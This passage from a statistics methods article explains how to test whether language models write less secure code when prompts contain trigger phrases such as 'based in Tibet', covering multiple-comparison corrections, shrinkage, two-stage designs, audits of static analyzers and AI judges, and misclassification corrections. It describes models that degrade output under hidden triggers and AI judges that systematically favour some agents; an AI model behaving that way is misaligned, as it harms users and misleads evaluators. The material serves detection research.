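The highest rate in the press coverage, 42.1% for the Islamic State, might pass. A share of 250 answers would be a multiple of 0.4%, and 42.1% isn't, so CrowdStrike probably left out refusals. If the reported 61% refusal rate left about 98 answers, the p-value against 19% would be about 0.00003. The refusals make the difference hard to interpret, but chance alone is a poor explanation for it.

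Bonferroni is too strict here because all 120 comparisons share a baseline. A better check is to calculate how often the highest of 120 rates would exceed the measured baseline by at least 8.2 points if every configuration had a true rate of 19%. If answers were independent, this would happen in about a quarter of experiments.

But the answers aren't independent, because every configuration used the same 50 tasks. If half of the variance lies between tasks, and the triggers have no effect on any task, the figure falls from a quarter to about 3%. A paired analysis could therefore make an unremarkable result significant. It could also weaken the evidence that the result generalizes to other tasks, if the Tibet trigger's effect varies greatly between tasks.

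The pattern of the results supports CrowdStrike's claim. False positives would be as likely for a drug company or a carmaker as for Tibet, yet the triggers CrowdStrike names are the politically sensitive ones it set out to study. How strongly this supports the claim depends on how many other phrases also reached significance, which the company doesn't report.

### Pooling the configurations that share a trigger

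The same data probably allow a much stronger test. The total of 121 suggests that CrowdStrike combined each of 12 generic contexts with each of nine geopolitical settings, counting "none" as an option in both groups, though the company doesn't confirm this.

If this reconstruction is right, "based in Tibet" appears in 12 configurations totaling 3,000 answers, and another 3,000 answers cover the same 12 contexts without a geopolitical phrase. Comparing the two groups estimates the phrase's average effect across contexts. Differences between industries no longer distort the result, because each industry appears equally often in both groups. Only eight comparisons remain, one for each geopolitical phrase, so the Bonferroni threshold rises from 0.0004 to 0.00625.

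| Analysis | Answers per side | Comparisons | Difference detectable with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate configurations, uncorrected | 250 | 120 | 10 |
| Separate configurations, Bonferroni | 250 | 120 | 16 |
| Pooled by phrase, uncorrected | 3,000 | 8 | 2.9 |
| Pooled by phrase, Bonferroni | 3,000 | 8 | 3.7 |

These figures assume a flaw rate of about 20% and independent answers. The pooled figures are optimistic for conclusions about other tasks, because the 3,000 answers come from only 50 tasks. If the effect of a phrase has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, as in the earlier example, the smallest detectable difference is about 4.5 points before correction and 5.7 after. Refusals also reduce the sample. If DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests in every context that mentioned Falun Gong, about 1,650 of the 3,000 answers would remain.

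Pooling can hide an effect that appears in only one context. A 12-point rise for control systems in Tibet, with no change in the other 11 contexts, would average out to one point. A test for such an interaction compares two differences, each based on 250 answers per configuration, and the standard error of that comparison is about five points. The experiment could detect a general reaction to Tibet far more easily than a reaction to one combination.

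Gupta and colleagues' 18 personas show how much the analysis can matter. They also form a factorial design, covering every combination of nationality, gender and experience. When the team compared Gemini's correctness score under each persona with its score under the neutral prompt, eight of the 18 p-values were below 0.05. After correction for multiple comparisons, only one result remained significant, a fall of 3.6 points for an Indian non-binary junior developer (p = 0.0007). The Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg methods all gave this same result.

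That comparison relies on one run of the neutral prompt. Compared with the average of the other 17 personas, the same persona scored only 2.1 points lower, with a p-value of about 0.006, which misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0028. Averaging the published scores by attribute gives a different picture:

| Attribute | Average share of puzzles solved | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Junior 65.4%, senior 66.5% | 0.001 |
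| Nationality | Brazilian 65.6%, Indian 65.8%, Spanish 66.3% | 0.15 |
| Gender | Woman 66.0%, man 66.1%, non-binary 65.7% | 0.7 |

The p-values are approximate because they rely on variation between runs inferred from the team's paired results, and they apply only to these puzzles. Even so, the effect of experience remains clearly significant after correction for three tests, and it doesn't depend on the neutral run. The persona that stood out on its own probably did so because it was a junior developer and had an unlucky run. Its nationality and gender probably had little effect.

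### Why the largest effect is usually exaggerated

A researcher who tests many triggers and reports the largest effect will usually overstate it, because the top trigger tends to have both a real effect and a chance error that inflates the estimate. Suppose the true effects of 120 triggers have a standard deviation of two points. Each estimate comes from 250 independent outputs with a flaw rate near 20%, so chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2.5²), or 3.2 points.

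The largest of 120 values from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.57 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the largest estimate about 8.3 points above average. Real differences between triggers account for only 4/10.4, or 38%, of the variance in the estimates, so the true effect behind that estimate averages only 3.2 points. The rest is luck, which no significance test removes. Correcting for multiple tests makes false positives rarer, but it can increase the exaggeration in the estimates that pass, because only very large ones do.

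CrowdStrike summarizes its findings as an increase of "up to 50%", which suggests that it chose the Tibet example because the rise was among the largest. If so, 8.2 points is probably an overestimate. The size of the overestimate depends on how much the other 119 estimates vary, which CrowdStrike hasn't published.

### Shrinkage or a second experiment

Shrinkage corrects the exaggeration without new data. The researcher estimates the real variance between triggers by subtracting the variance expected from chance from the observed variance of the estimates. In the example, this is 10.4 − 6.4 = 4. The researcher then moves every estimate toward the average by the same proportion, so an estimate 8.3 points above average ends up 3.2 points above it. A hierarchical model does this automatically.

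The method works well when many triggers have effects of similar size, but badly when one trigger has a much larger effect than the rest. If one trigger adds 10 points and the other 119 do nothing, the real variance is only 0.8, and the formula shrinks the 10 points to about 1.2. In a June 2026 draft on trials with several substudies, the FDA likewise says that borrowing information between groups of patients improves precision when a drug works similarly in all of them, but can bias the results if it works in only one. Conditional degradation could well be confined to a few triggers, so a researcher who uses shrinkage should choose a model that allows for rare large effects.

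A second experiment avoids this assumption. The researcher screens all the triggers with a small sample, then tests only the most suspicious ones on new outputs. The luck that put a trigger on the shortlist doesn't affect its new estimate, and the correction for multiple tests has to cover only the shortlisted triggers.

Suppose that one of 120 triggers has a real effect and the researcher can afford 30,250 outputs, as many as CrowdStrike collected per model. A single experiment uses about 230 outputs per trigger and 2,530 for the baseline, with Bonferroni over 120 tests. The alternative screens every trigger with 125 outputs, then gives each of the ten with the highest flaw rates another 1,160, with 3,660 for the baseline and Bonferroni over ten tests. If the baseline flaw rate is 20% and outputs are independent, the chance of finding the trigger is:

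| True effect (points) | One experiment | Screening and confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 20% |
| 8 | 18% | 77% |

The two-step design misses effects mostly during screening, where a four-point effect has only a 40% chance of reaching the top ten. A longer shortlist would include more such effects but leave fewer outputs for testing each trigger on it.

Confirmation should use new tasks as well as new outputs. A trigger can reach the shortlist because it happens to interact with a few of the original tasks, and repeating those tasks would confirm an effect that does not appear on other tasks. The researcher should report the confirmation estimate as the main result, without averaging in the screening data. Drug regulators take a similar view of trials whose design changes after an early look at the data. Under the international draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*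 (2025), the main estimate should generally have little or no bias, according to *Development of the ICH E20 Guideline on Adaptive Designs in Clinical Trials* (Bretz, Rantell and Koch).

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, used a version of this approach to study errors by AI judges of coding agents. Li developed the prompts on 40 tasks and used 250 others for the main analysis. Li also turned two patterns that had looked plausible in an earlier dataset into formal predictions before reading any results from the new ones. As predicted, judges wrongly accepted more of the failed work of more capable agents. The other predicted pattern, that judges wrongly accept more failed work on tasks that other agents can solve, changed direction between datasets.

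### Choices that multiply the number of tests

A researcher can run many tests while appearing to run one. A five-point severity scale such as CrowdStrike's has four possible cutoffs for calling a program vulnerable. The researcher can also count refusals as failures or exclude them, and can report the overall rate or the rate for any of ten categories of security task. These choices allow 4 × 2 × 11 = 88 analyses of each trigger, and using other scanners would add more. Many of the analyses overlap, so the risk of a false positive is lower than for 88 independent tests, but even ten independent tests at the 5% significance level have a 40% chance of producing at least one. A researcher can run into this problem without deliberately searching for a result, simply by settling on a cutoff after noticing that it gives a clearer picture.

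Corrections can't help if readers don't know how many analyses the researcher tried. The remedy is prespecification, which means fixing the analysis before seeing the results. The FDA asks drug companies to list all endpoints, time points, patient groups, doses and analyses in advance, and only then choose a correction that covers them. For a code experiment, the plan should name:

- the triggers, the baseline and the tasks
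- the scorer, its exact version and the severity cutoff
- the treatment of refusals and unreadable outputs
- the main test, the correction and the set of comparisons it covers

The researcher can still look at everything else. Exploratory results need no correction as long as they serve only to suggest new questions.

Researchers who prespecify their analysis must also choose how to combine several measures. They can merge them into a single outcome, such as "at least one serious flaw of any type". This needs only one test, but the result can come mostly from a change in the least harmful component. In RENAAL, a kidney trial that the FDA cites, 52% of first events were a doubling of a blood marker, 19% were kidney failure and 29% were deaths. A report on code should likewise show which flaws make up the total.

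A stricter rule would require two scorers, such as CodeQL and an AI judge, to each show a significant rise. Using two scorers would then require no multiple-testing correction, because both tests must be significant. However, the rule reduces power. If each test has 80% power and the two are independent, both will detect a real rise only 64% of the time.

A plan can be useful even if it has flaws or changes later. During Li's study, one of four judge models stopped responding before it had finished the main dataset. Li limited the main analysis to the other three and logged the change, noting that nobody had yet read the verdicts. A review of the plan also found that some of its decision rules were uninformative, so Li reported additional analyses alongside the original ones. Readers can use the log to identify which changes the results could have influenced. However, Li kept the plan in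 a private repository and acknowledges that this is weaker evidence than a public record with an independent timestamp.

### When missing a real trigger is costly

Strict correction protects against false alarms, but a security team may worry more about missing a real trigger. Suppose five of 120 triggers each raise the flaw rate from 20% to 28%, and the researcher collects 250 independent outputs for each trigger and for the baseline. Without correction, the experiment detects 2.8 of the five on average, along with 2.9 false increases. Bonferroni correction lowers the average number of real triggers detected to 0.4. Benjamini–Hochberg detects only slightly more, because real triggers are so rare in the set.

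Drug regulators don't always require correction either. In its 2026 draft, the FDA generally advises against controlling the family-wise error rate across different drugs that share a control group. Separate trials of the same drugs would need no such correction, and the expected number of false positives is the same either way. The FDA makes an exception for closely related treatments, such as several doses or formulations of one drug.

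By that reasoning, a researcher who makes separate claims about Tibet and the Islamic State could test each at the 5% level. But the 12 contexts that mention Tibet resemble 12 formulations of one drug, so a claim based on the context with the worst result needs a correction for multiple testing. The broader claim that a model writes worse code for politically sensitive groups also needs one if a result for any one of several groups would be enough to support it.

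The FDA also notes that sharing a control group makes at least one false positive less likely than in separate trials, but makes several at once more likely. The eight p-values below 0.05 in Gupta and colleagues' study could be false positives that occurred together for this reason.

A better way to avoid missing triggers is to screen leniently and then apply a strict test to confirm the results. In the example with five real triggers, this two-step design would find three or four of them on average with the same 30,250 outputs, and the chance of any false positive would stay at or below 5%. Researchers can usually follow up a suspicious result from a language model in days, whereas a drug trial might need years and thousands of new patients. A company that can't wait for confirmation can add human review for requests that contain a suspected trigger, without claiming that the trigger is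 real.

A further problem is that a security team may keep thinking of new triggers, so it doesn't know how many tests it will eventually run. EFPIA (2023), the European drug industry's association, raised the equivalent problem for trials that keep adding treatments, and pointed regulators to "online" methods that control errors as new tests arrive. A simple version gives the first trigger half of the 5%, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, which keeps the total from exceeding 5%. The thresholds soon become very strict, which is another reason to test the most plausible triggers first.

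## Checking the scorer against human review and execution

Statistical corrections guard against chance findings, but they don't correct errors in the scorer's labels. To find out how often those labels are wrong, a researcher audits the scorer by comparing some of its labels with reference labels from expert review, security tests or exploits.

### Accuracy on AI-written code

Static analyzers can miss almost all the security flaws in AI-written code. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on Python programs that three models wrote for SecEvalPlus, a benchmark with separate tests for function and security. The analyzers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed the security tests. SecEvalPlus is a hard case for static analysis because many of its flaws leave no pattern in the code for a rule to match.

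Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, compared three analyzers and two AI judges with their own manual review. The programs came from Mistral-7B, a small model, after extra training meant to make its code safer. The paper's 2025 preprint gives counts for 42 programs (its text says 44), half of them flawed:

| Scorer | Flawed programs flagged (of 21) | Sound programs flagged (of 21) | Youden's J |
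|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 | 0.14 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (AI judge) | 20 | 18 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3-70B (AI judge) | 21 | 21 | 0.00 |

The analyzers missed most of the flaws, while the judges flagged nearly everything. In one case, Qwen reported that a program leaked data through its logs, but the program kept no logs. All five scorers have a J close to zero, which would make them almost useless for comparing conditions. The sample is too small to rank them, since the 95% interval for Bearer, which has the highest J, runs from about −0.14 to 0.43. Both judges are old models, and newer ones may do better.

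Analyzers can even differ on the direction of a change. Dai and colleagues tested PromSec, a method that rewrites a prompt until an analyzer such as Bandit stops finding flaws in the resulting code. With two of the models, the code became less secure according to Bearer but more secure according to Bandit. Bandit's result deserves less weight here because PromSec had rewritten the prompts to eliminate Bandit's alerts.

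### Accuracy on known flaws in other projects

Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, used ten small C# projects with 63 known vulnerabilities. They checked every finding from three analyzers and three language models against the list. Adding up their results across projects gives:

| Scorer | Findings | Correct | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
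| SonarQube | 15 | 13 | 87% | 21% |
| CodeQL | 26 | 21 | 81% | 33% |
| Snyk Code | 57 | 42 | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 55 | 74% | 87% |
| Mistral Large | 61 | 48 | 79% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70 | 52 | 74% | 83% |

Precision is the share of findings that are correct. Gnieciak and Szandala calculate it for each project and average the results, which puts SonarQube last at 57%. The average counts its precision as zero in the four projects where it reported nothing. When the findings from all projects are pooled, SonarQube has the highest precision of the six.

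The language models found more of the flaws, but the test favored them. Their prompt listed the kinds of flaw the projects contained, and a finding counted as correct even if it gave the wrong line.

Vulnerabilities are much harder to find in real projects. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on 265 known vulnerabilities in open-source C, C++ and Java projects. CodeQL found 37 of them (14%). Two AI coding agents that could search the whole project, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, found 62% and 72%, although some of the vulnerabilities may have appeared in the models' training data.

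The team also ran the tools on the current code of 24 projects and modules, where nobody has a full list of the flaws. In the team's sample of CodeQL warnings, 86% of those for C and C++ and 77% of those for Java were false alarms. Codex did best, with 9 false alarms among 44 warnings. But Codex also supplied the reference labels, including those for its own warnings. The team checked 621 of its labels by hand and agreed with 94% of them.

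Neither study reports a specificity, because nobody can count all the flawless places in a project's code that a tool might have flagged. Both studies also count individual flaws, whereas an experiment on conditional degradation usually labels whole programs. Their figures are therefore a poor substitute for auditing the experiment's own outputs.

### Requiring two tools to agree

Counting a program as flawed only when two tools both flag it reduces false alarms but misses more flaws. Suppose each tool has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 85%, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to flag a program raises specificity to 98% but lowers sensitivity to 49%. Accepting a flag from either tool raises sensitivity to 91% but lowers specificity to 72%. Real tools often share rules and blind spots, so combining them usually changes these rates by less.

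*SECDRIFT* is an extreme example of overlap between scanners. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran flagged a program if either Bandit or Semgrep raised an alert, which gave 515 programs. Requiring alerts from both reduced that to 363. Semgrep flagged no program that Bandit had missed, so requiring either alert was the same as using Bandit alone, and requiring both was the same as using Semgrep alone.

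The strict rule probably discarded many real flaws. In a spot check of 50 findings, 92% were real. If that share holds for all 515 programs, only about 41 were false alarms, so at least 110 of the 152 discarded programs were flawed. The rule also removed all 40 alerts on the file-reading task and narrowed the gap between the baseline and industry prompts from 2.7 points to 1.1.

### What unflagged programs can hide

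A spot check of flagged outputs measures the scorer's precision, but not how many flawed outputs it misses. A scorer that flags one program out of 1,000, and is right about that one, has perfect precision even if 300 of the others are flawed.

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran therefore also reviewed 90 programs that neither analyzer had flagged, 15 from each of the six tasks without any alerts. They labelled the programs independently and then settled their disagreements. They found 24 vulnerable programs: the 14 of 15 cross-site scripting programs mentioned earlier, 7 of the 15 for weak cryptography, two with predictable random numbers and one with an SQL injection flaw. All 30 programs from the tasks on hard-coded credentials and certificate checks were sound.

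The six tasks produced about 2,770 programs, so a miss rate of 24 in 90 implies that the analyzers missed roughly 740 flawed programs. If the spot check is representative, they correctly flagged only about 470. Their sensitivity was therefore at most about 39%, and at least 29% of all the programs were flawed, although the analyzers flagged only 12%. Sensitivity could be lower because the review did not cover unflagged programs from the other three tasks.

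The review is much less informative about differences between conditions. The reviewers found missed flaws in 8 of 29 baseline programs, 10 of 29 with the sector's vocabulary and 6 of 32 with the industry prompts. The industry rate minus the baseline rate is −9 points, with a 95% interval from about −30 to 12. Since these tasks make up two thirds of the experiment, the missed flaws could have shifted the overall flaw rate by anywhere from −20 to +8 points. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran conclude that the misses do not affect their main result. This is true of the flag rate, but the unflagged programs could hide a real effect much larger than the 2.7-point gap.

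### Drawing the audit sample

A useful audit covers both flagged and unflagged outputs. Suppose that a model writes 1,000 programs in one condition, 200 of them flawed, and that the scorer has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 85%. It flags 260 programs. The researcher, who doesn't know how accurate the scorer is, picks 100 flagged and 200 unflagged programs at random for expert review:

| Scorer's label | Programs | Reviewed | Weight | Flawed among those reviewed | Estimated total flawed |
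|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 260 | 100 | 2.6 | 54 | 140 |
| Unflagged | 740 | 200 | 3.7 | 16 | 59 |

Each reviewed program's weight is the number of programs it represents. Applying the weights gives an estimated 199 flawed programs, of which the scorer flagged 140, for a sensitivity of 70%. The same calculation for sound programs gives a specificity of 85%. Without weights, the sensitivity would appear to be 54/70, or 77%, and the specificity 184/230, or 80%.

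Weighting the review sample by the scorer's actual flag rate matters more when flags are rare. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports a manual check of 40 AI-written outputs, half flagged by CodeQL and half not. The check found one false alarm and two missed flaws, which the paper reports as a sensitivity of 90.5% (19 of 21). That figure applies only if CodeQL flags half of all outputs. If it flags 10%, the same error rates give 9.5 correctly flagged flaws and 9 missed ones per 100 outputs, a sensitivity of 51%.

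Most of the reviewers' time is best spent on the unflagged group. In the example, the 16 missed flaws in the sample imply 59 missed flaws in total, with a 95% interval from about 31 to 87. That uncertainty alone allows a sensitivity anywhere from 62% to 82%. Sampling separately by type of flaw also helps, because misses tend to cluster in certain types. A sample of 90 programs without cross-site scripting or cryptography tasks would have made the *SECDRIFT* analyzers look far better.

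The researcher should draw such a sample in every condition, using the same tasks in each. The researcher can also examine the most suspicious or confusing outputs to learn how the scorer fails, but these belong in a separate sample. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reports that one scorer's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.669 on a sample weighted toward hard cases and 0.916 on a balanced one.

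### When a scorer's errors depend on the prompt

Crayton's study shows why one figure for a scorer's accuracy across all conditions isn't enough. Six models answered 180 questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. The follow-up prompts included one that neutrally asked the model to reconsider and others that insisted the film was real. An automatic scorer then marked each answer that made an unsupported claim, using fixed rules for clear cases and an AI judge for the rest.

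In the balanced audit of 288 answers, the F1 score was 0.916, but the false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. F1 does not count sound answers that the scorer correctly passes, so it can stay high while the false-positive rate varies. However, the audit had only 48 answers per prompt, and the highest rate comes from 7 false positives among 21 sound answers. A test for any difference between the prompts gave p = 0.11, so the variation could be due to chance.

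A second audit compared the scorer with a reference model on the same 300 combinations of model and question under each prompt:

| Comparison | Difference by the scorer (points) | Difference by the reference model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| User sounds certain vs neutral | 9.3 | 2.3 (−3.2 to 7.8) |
| User insists and wants a direct answer vs neutral | 11.3 | 7.0 (2.1 to 11.8) |
| User insists vs user asks the model to assume existence | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) |

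The scorer overstated the first difference by 7.0 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8. This estimate is stronger evidence than the varying false-positive rates because it measures the error in the comparison itself. The third comparison was almost unaffected, so a scorer that is misleading for one pair of prompts can still be adequate for another.

All the reference labels came from AI models. A second reference model disagreed with the first on 4.75% of answers but gave the same 2.3-point difference. The two models could still share mistakes, and changing seven of the 600 labels would erase the difference.

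Even 300 pairs leave an uncertainty of nearly six points on either side, which could hide a four-point effect or produce a false one. Reducing it to two points would take about 2,500 pairs. Measuring the false-alarm rates separately also takes a large sample, about 900 sound programs per condition to detect a rise from 15% to 20% with 80% power. If 80% of the programs are sound, such a rise could by itself create an apparent four-point shift.

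Li's study of AI judges is closer to code security, and its reference standard doesn't depend on another model's opinion. In the study, 35 coding agents tried to fix 250 real programming issues. The agents all used the same simple software but ran different models or settings. Three AI judges read each proposed fix, or patch, and decided whether it solved the issue. Li compared their verdicts with the results of running the project's tests.

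For the median agent, the judges Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted 66% of the patches that failed the tests, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. The rate varied widely between agents, from 7.5% to 95% for Gemini. Some agents fail on different issues from others, so Li also compared patches for the same issue with the same test result. The judges' verdicts still depended on which agent had written the patch (p = 0.0001 for every judge).

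These errors can create an apparent improvement. When developers changed the settings and supporting software of an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tests showed the share of issues it solved falling by 0.4 points. GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's a gain of 9.6, both statistically significant. Two prompts to one model will usually produce more similar code than two different agents, so the errors in a prompt experiment may be smaller, but the effects it looks for are small too.

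### How a static analyzer's errors could vary

Crayton and Li studied AI judges, so their results don't show that a static analyzer's errors vary between prompts. An analyzer has fixed rules and doesn't receive the prompt, but its error rates can still change if the prompt changes the kind of code the model writes.

The choice of framework or library is probably the most important way a prompt could change how many flaws CodeQL misses. CodeQL needs information about which functions bring in untrusted data, allocate memory or do something dangerous. In the project-scale study, Li and colleagues found that CodeQL detected 3 of 50 memory leaks without information about each project's own memory functions, and 28 after they listed those functions. If a mention of Tibet led a model to choose a less common web framework, CodeQL could miss more flaws and make the code look safer.

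Coding habits can cause false alarms in the same way. CodeQL raised 6,345 warnings about possible null pointers (references to nothing, which can crash a program) in the multimedia project GPAC. The researchers traced 4,827 of them to a single convention, in which programmers skip the check that CodeQL looks for because certain functions never return a null pointer. A prompt that made a model adopt a similar convention would raise the flag rate without making the code worse.

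Longer code gives an analyzer more chances to raise a false alarm. If 15% of sound programs set off a false alarm, and alarms occur at a constant rate per line, making the programs 30% longer would raise that share to 19%. Some models' programs grew by more than 30% under the *SECDRIFT* industry prompts. Length can also cause misses, and this may affect AI judges too. In the project-scale study, the flaws that Codex and Claude Code missed tended to be in larger files.

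Code that doesn't parse produces no alerts, so a trigger that made 10% of programs unparseable and changed nothing else would lower the flag rate from 26% to 23.4%. The parse rate is easy to check. In *SECDRIFT*, about 98% of programs parsed in all three main conditions, so parse failures did not distort its results.

A researcher can test the other possibilities directly. They can rewrite baseline programs that have known flaws, using the libraries and layout common in the test condition, and confirm that the flaws can still be triggered. If the analyzer now catches fewer of them, its sensitivity depends on the style. Rewriting sound programs in the same way tests whether the style causes extra false alarms.

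AI judges can be sensitive to habits that don't affect the outcome. In a second experiment, Li compared two customer-service agents whose true success depended on the final state of a database. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o did 9 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher. The written policy told agents not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude often did both, and GPT-6 Sol cited this rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. It never cited the rule in rejecting GPT-4o's successful conversations. The judge was partly measuring compliance with a rule that isn't part of the reference standard. A security judge that penalizes missing comments could make a similar mistake.

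### Hiding the condition from reviewers

Human reviewers can also be biased. Clinical trials often address this with endpoint adjudication, in which a committee decides whether each patient had, for example, a heart attack. The members follow written definitions and don't know which treatment the patient received. A code audit can do the same by giving two reviewers a written definition of a flaw, not telling them which condition produced the code, and having a third reviewer settle disagreements.

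Committees can usually assess only the events that the trial's doctors refer to them, so they remove false alarms but don't find heart attacks that nobody reported. A trial may therefore also search medical records for signs of missed events. Similarly, reviewing only the programs that a scorer flagged doesn't find the faulty programs it missed.

Reviewers should not see the scorer's label either, because seeing an alert on a particular line makes them more likely to agree with it. Mixing flagged and unflagged programs in random order prevents them from guessing the label. Crayton hid both the automatic labels and the hypotheses from the reference models. In *SECDRIFT*, by contrast, the two people who designed the experiment also reviewed the code. They chose all 90 programs from tasks without alerts, so they knew the analyzers had flagged none of them. They don't mention hiding the condition,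 which would have been difficult because the code contained words such as "reactor" and "patient".

Replacing words that could reveal a program's condition with neutral ones helps with human reviewers, as it does with an AI judge. The researcher can check how well this worked by asking reviewers to guess the condition of each program. If they do no better than chance, knowledge of the condition is unlikely to have influenced their labels.

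### Choosing between reviewers, tests and exploits

Expert review can cover any type of flaw, including a missing ownership check, but experts disagree. The *SECDRIFT* reviewers initially gave the same label to 83% of programs, with a kappa of 0.62 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). All 15 disagreements, mostly in cryptography and cross-site scripting, were about whether a program was sound or contained a missed flaw. One borderline case was a password hashed with a method that is sound in principle but too fast to resist guessing. With 15 disagreements and only 24 flaws found, a written rule for borderline cases could change the estimated miss rate considerably.

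A successful exploit shows that an attacker can use a flaw, but a failed one is weaker evidence that the code is secure, because the program may have other flaws or may not work at all. Dai and colleagues found that a security method had deleted everything from one program except its imports and the function's first line, so no exploit could succeed against it. Lunghi and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which an analyzer warns against making a web server reachable from other computers, although the task requires it. If a model follows the warning, the exploits can't reach its server, so the rate of successful attacks falls even though the code is no more secure. Researchers should therefore run functional tests first and report broken programs separately.

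Tests can also be wrong. Li had another AI model, GPT-5.5, review a sample of patches without seeing the test results or the judges' verdicts. It disagreed with the tests on 23% of the patches that failed them but were accepted by most judges, and on 49% of those that passed but were rejected by most judges. Where the tests and all the judges agreed, it disagreed on only about 3%. For 18 of the 41 disputed failures, GPT-5.5 reported that the tests might require more than the issue asked for. GPT-5.5 could also have made mistakes, and no independent person has yet reviewed the patches. The pattern suggests that human reviewers would find most test errors where judges and tests disagree.

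The best reference standard often combines methods. Exploits suit SQL injection and cross-site scripting, because an attack either works or doesn't, while weak cryptography usually needs expert review. Each method has to work equally well in every condition. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran wrote functional tests for seven of their nine tasks, and 95.7% of the baseline programs passed. They could not run the same tests on the industry programs, because the industry prompts had changed the names of functions and their inputs. Similarly, an exploit that sends its attack to a field called "username" would fail if the test prompt led the model to call the field "operator", and the code would wrongly look safer.

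## How scorer errors distort a difference and how to correct it

Researchers can audit a scorer to estimate its sensitivity and specificity. They can then use these estimates to calculate how the scorer's errors change the measured difference between two conditions, and how far they can correct for those errors.

### Equal errors shrink a difference

A scorer flags a program either because it has found a real flaw or because it has raised a false alarm. If p is the true flaw rate, the flag rate is

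f = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Since 1 − specificity is the false-positive rate, and J is the sensitivity minus that rate, the equation simplifies to

f = false-positive rate + J × p.

The scorer from the earlier examples (sensitivity 70%, specificity 85%, J 0.55) therefore turns a flaw rate of 20% into a flag rate of 26%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect scorer overstates low rates and understates high ones. This scorer switches from overstating to understating at a flaw rate of 33%.

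If the error rates are the same in both conditions, the false-positive rate cancels when the researcher subtracts one flag rate from the other:

f₁ − f₀ = J × (p₁ − p₀).

A true rise from 20% to 24% therefore appears as a rise from 26% to 28.2%. The difference shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.2. The risk ratio also falls, from 1.20 to 1.08, because false alarms inflate both rates.

The smaller difference is harder to detect. Reaching 80% power takes about 1,680 independent programs per condition with perfect labels and about 6,400 with this scorer. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* describes a trial of 2,512 patients in which software checks their records for whether they discussed the goals of their care. The trial could detect a difference of 5.4 points if the software made no errors, but only differences of nearly 10 points or more if its sensitivity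 and specificity were both 80%.

If the scorer's error rates are the same in both groups, its errors can't create a difference where none exists, so they don't add false positives. *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* makes the same point about studies that misjudge who was exposed to a hazard. But equal error rates make a claim of no effect look stronger than it is. In *SECDRIFT*, the analyzers caught at most 39% of flawed programs and raised few false alarms, so J was at most about 0.38. Dividing the pooled 90% interval for the change in flags by 0.38 gives an interval for the change in true flaws of about −17 to 3.4 points, so the result no longer passes the non-inferiority test with a three-point margin. Uncertainty about J would widen the interval further.

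### Unequal errors can create or hide one

When the error rates differ between conditions, the flag rates differ by

f₁ − f₀ = J₀ × (p₁ − p₀) + δ,

where J₀ is the scorer's J at baseline and

δ = change in sensitivity × p₁ + change in false-positive rate × (1 − p₁).

This extra term can be positive or negative. Li traces the distinction between equal and differential error to papers on medical statistics by Bross (1954) and Copeland and colleagues (1977).

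Under the test condition in the example, a fall in sensitivity from 70% to 61% would hide the four-point rise completely, while a rise in the false-positive rate from 15% to 18% would double the visible difference. When 24% of programs are flawed, a change in the false-positive rate matters about three times as much as an equal change in sensitivity, because there are about three sound programs for every flawed one. On tasks where most code is flawed, a change in sensitivity matters more.

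Li measured both effects in the study of AI judges that compared successive versions of coding agents. Three judges each compared 20 pairs of versions, and 32 of the 60 comparisons had a detectable differential error. Only about 1% would have if the judges had made the same errors whichever agent wrote the code. On average, differential error shifted the measured difference 6.8 points in favor of the newer version, and shrinkage offset about 4 of those points, leaving a net error of 2.8 points.

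Even a scorer whose error rates on each task are the same in both conditions can get the direction of a difference wrong. Suppose a trigger makes a model omit an ownership check on ten of 100 tasks but avoid SQL injection on six others. The true flaw rate rises by four points. If the scorer's J is 0.2 for missing checks and 0.8 for injections, the expected change in flags is (10 × 0.2 − 6 × 0.8)/100, a fall of 2.8 points. Li derives the general result. The measured difference depends on J for the tasks whose outcomes change, so a high average J over all tasks does not make it reliable. In Li's data on web agents, J averaged 0.55 on tasks where two agents had different outcomes and 0.67 on the rest, although errors in the reference labels may explain part of that gap.

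### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the flag-rate equation for p gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (f − false-positive rate) / J.

A flag rate of 28.2% becomes (28.2 − 15)/0.55 = 24%, the true rate. In practice, the researcher has to estimate the error rates from a validation sample, which adds uncertainty. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance as

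[ f(1 − f)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / J²,

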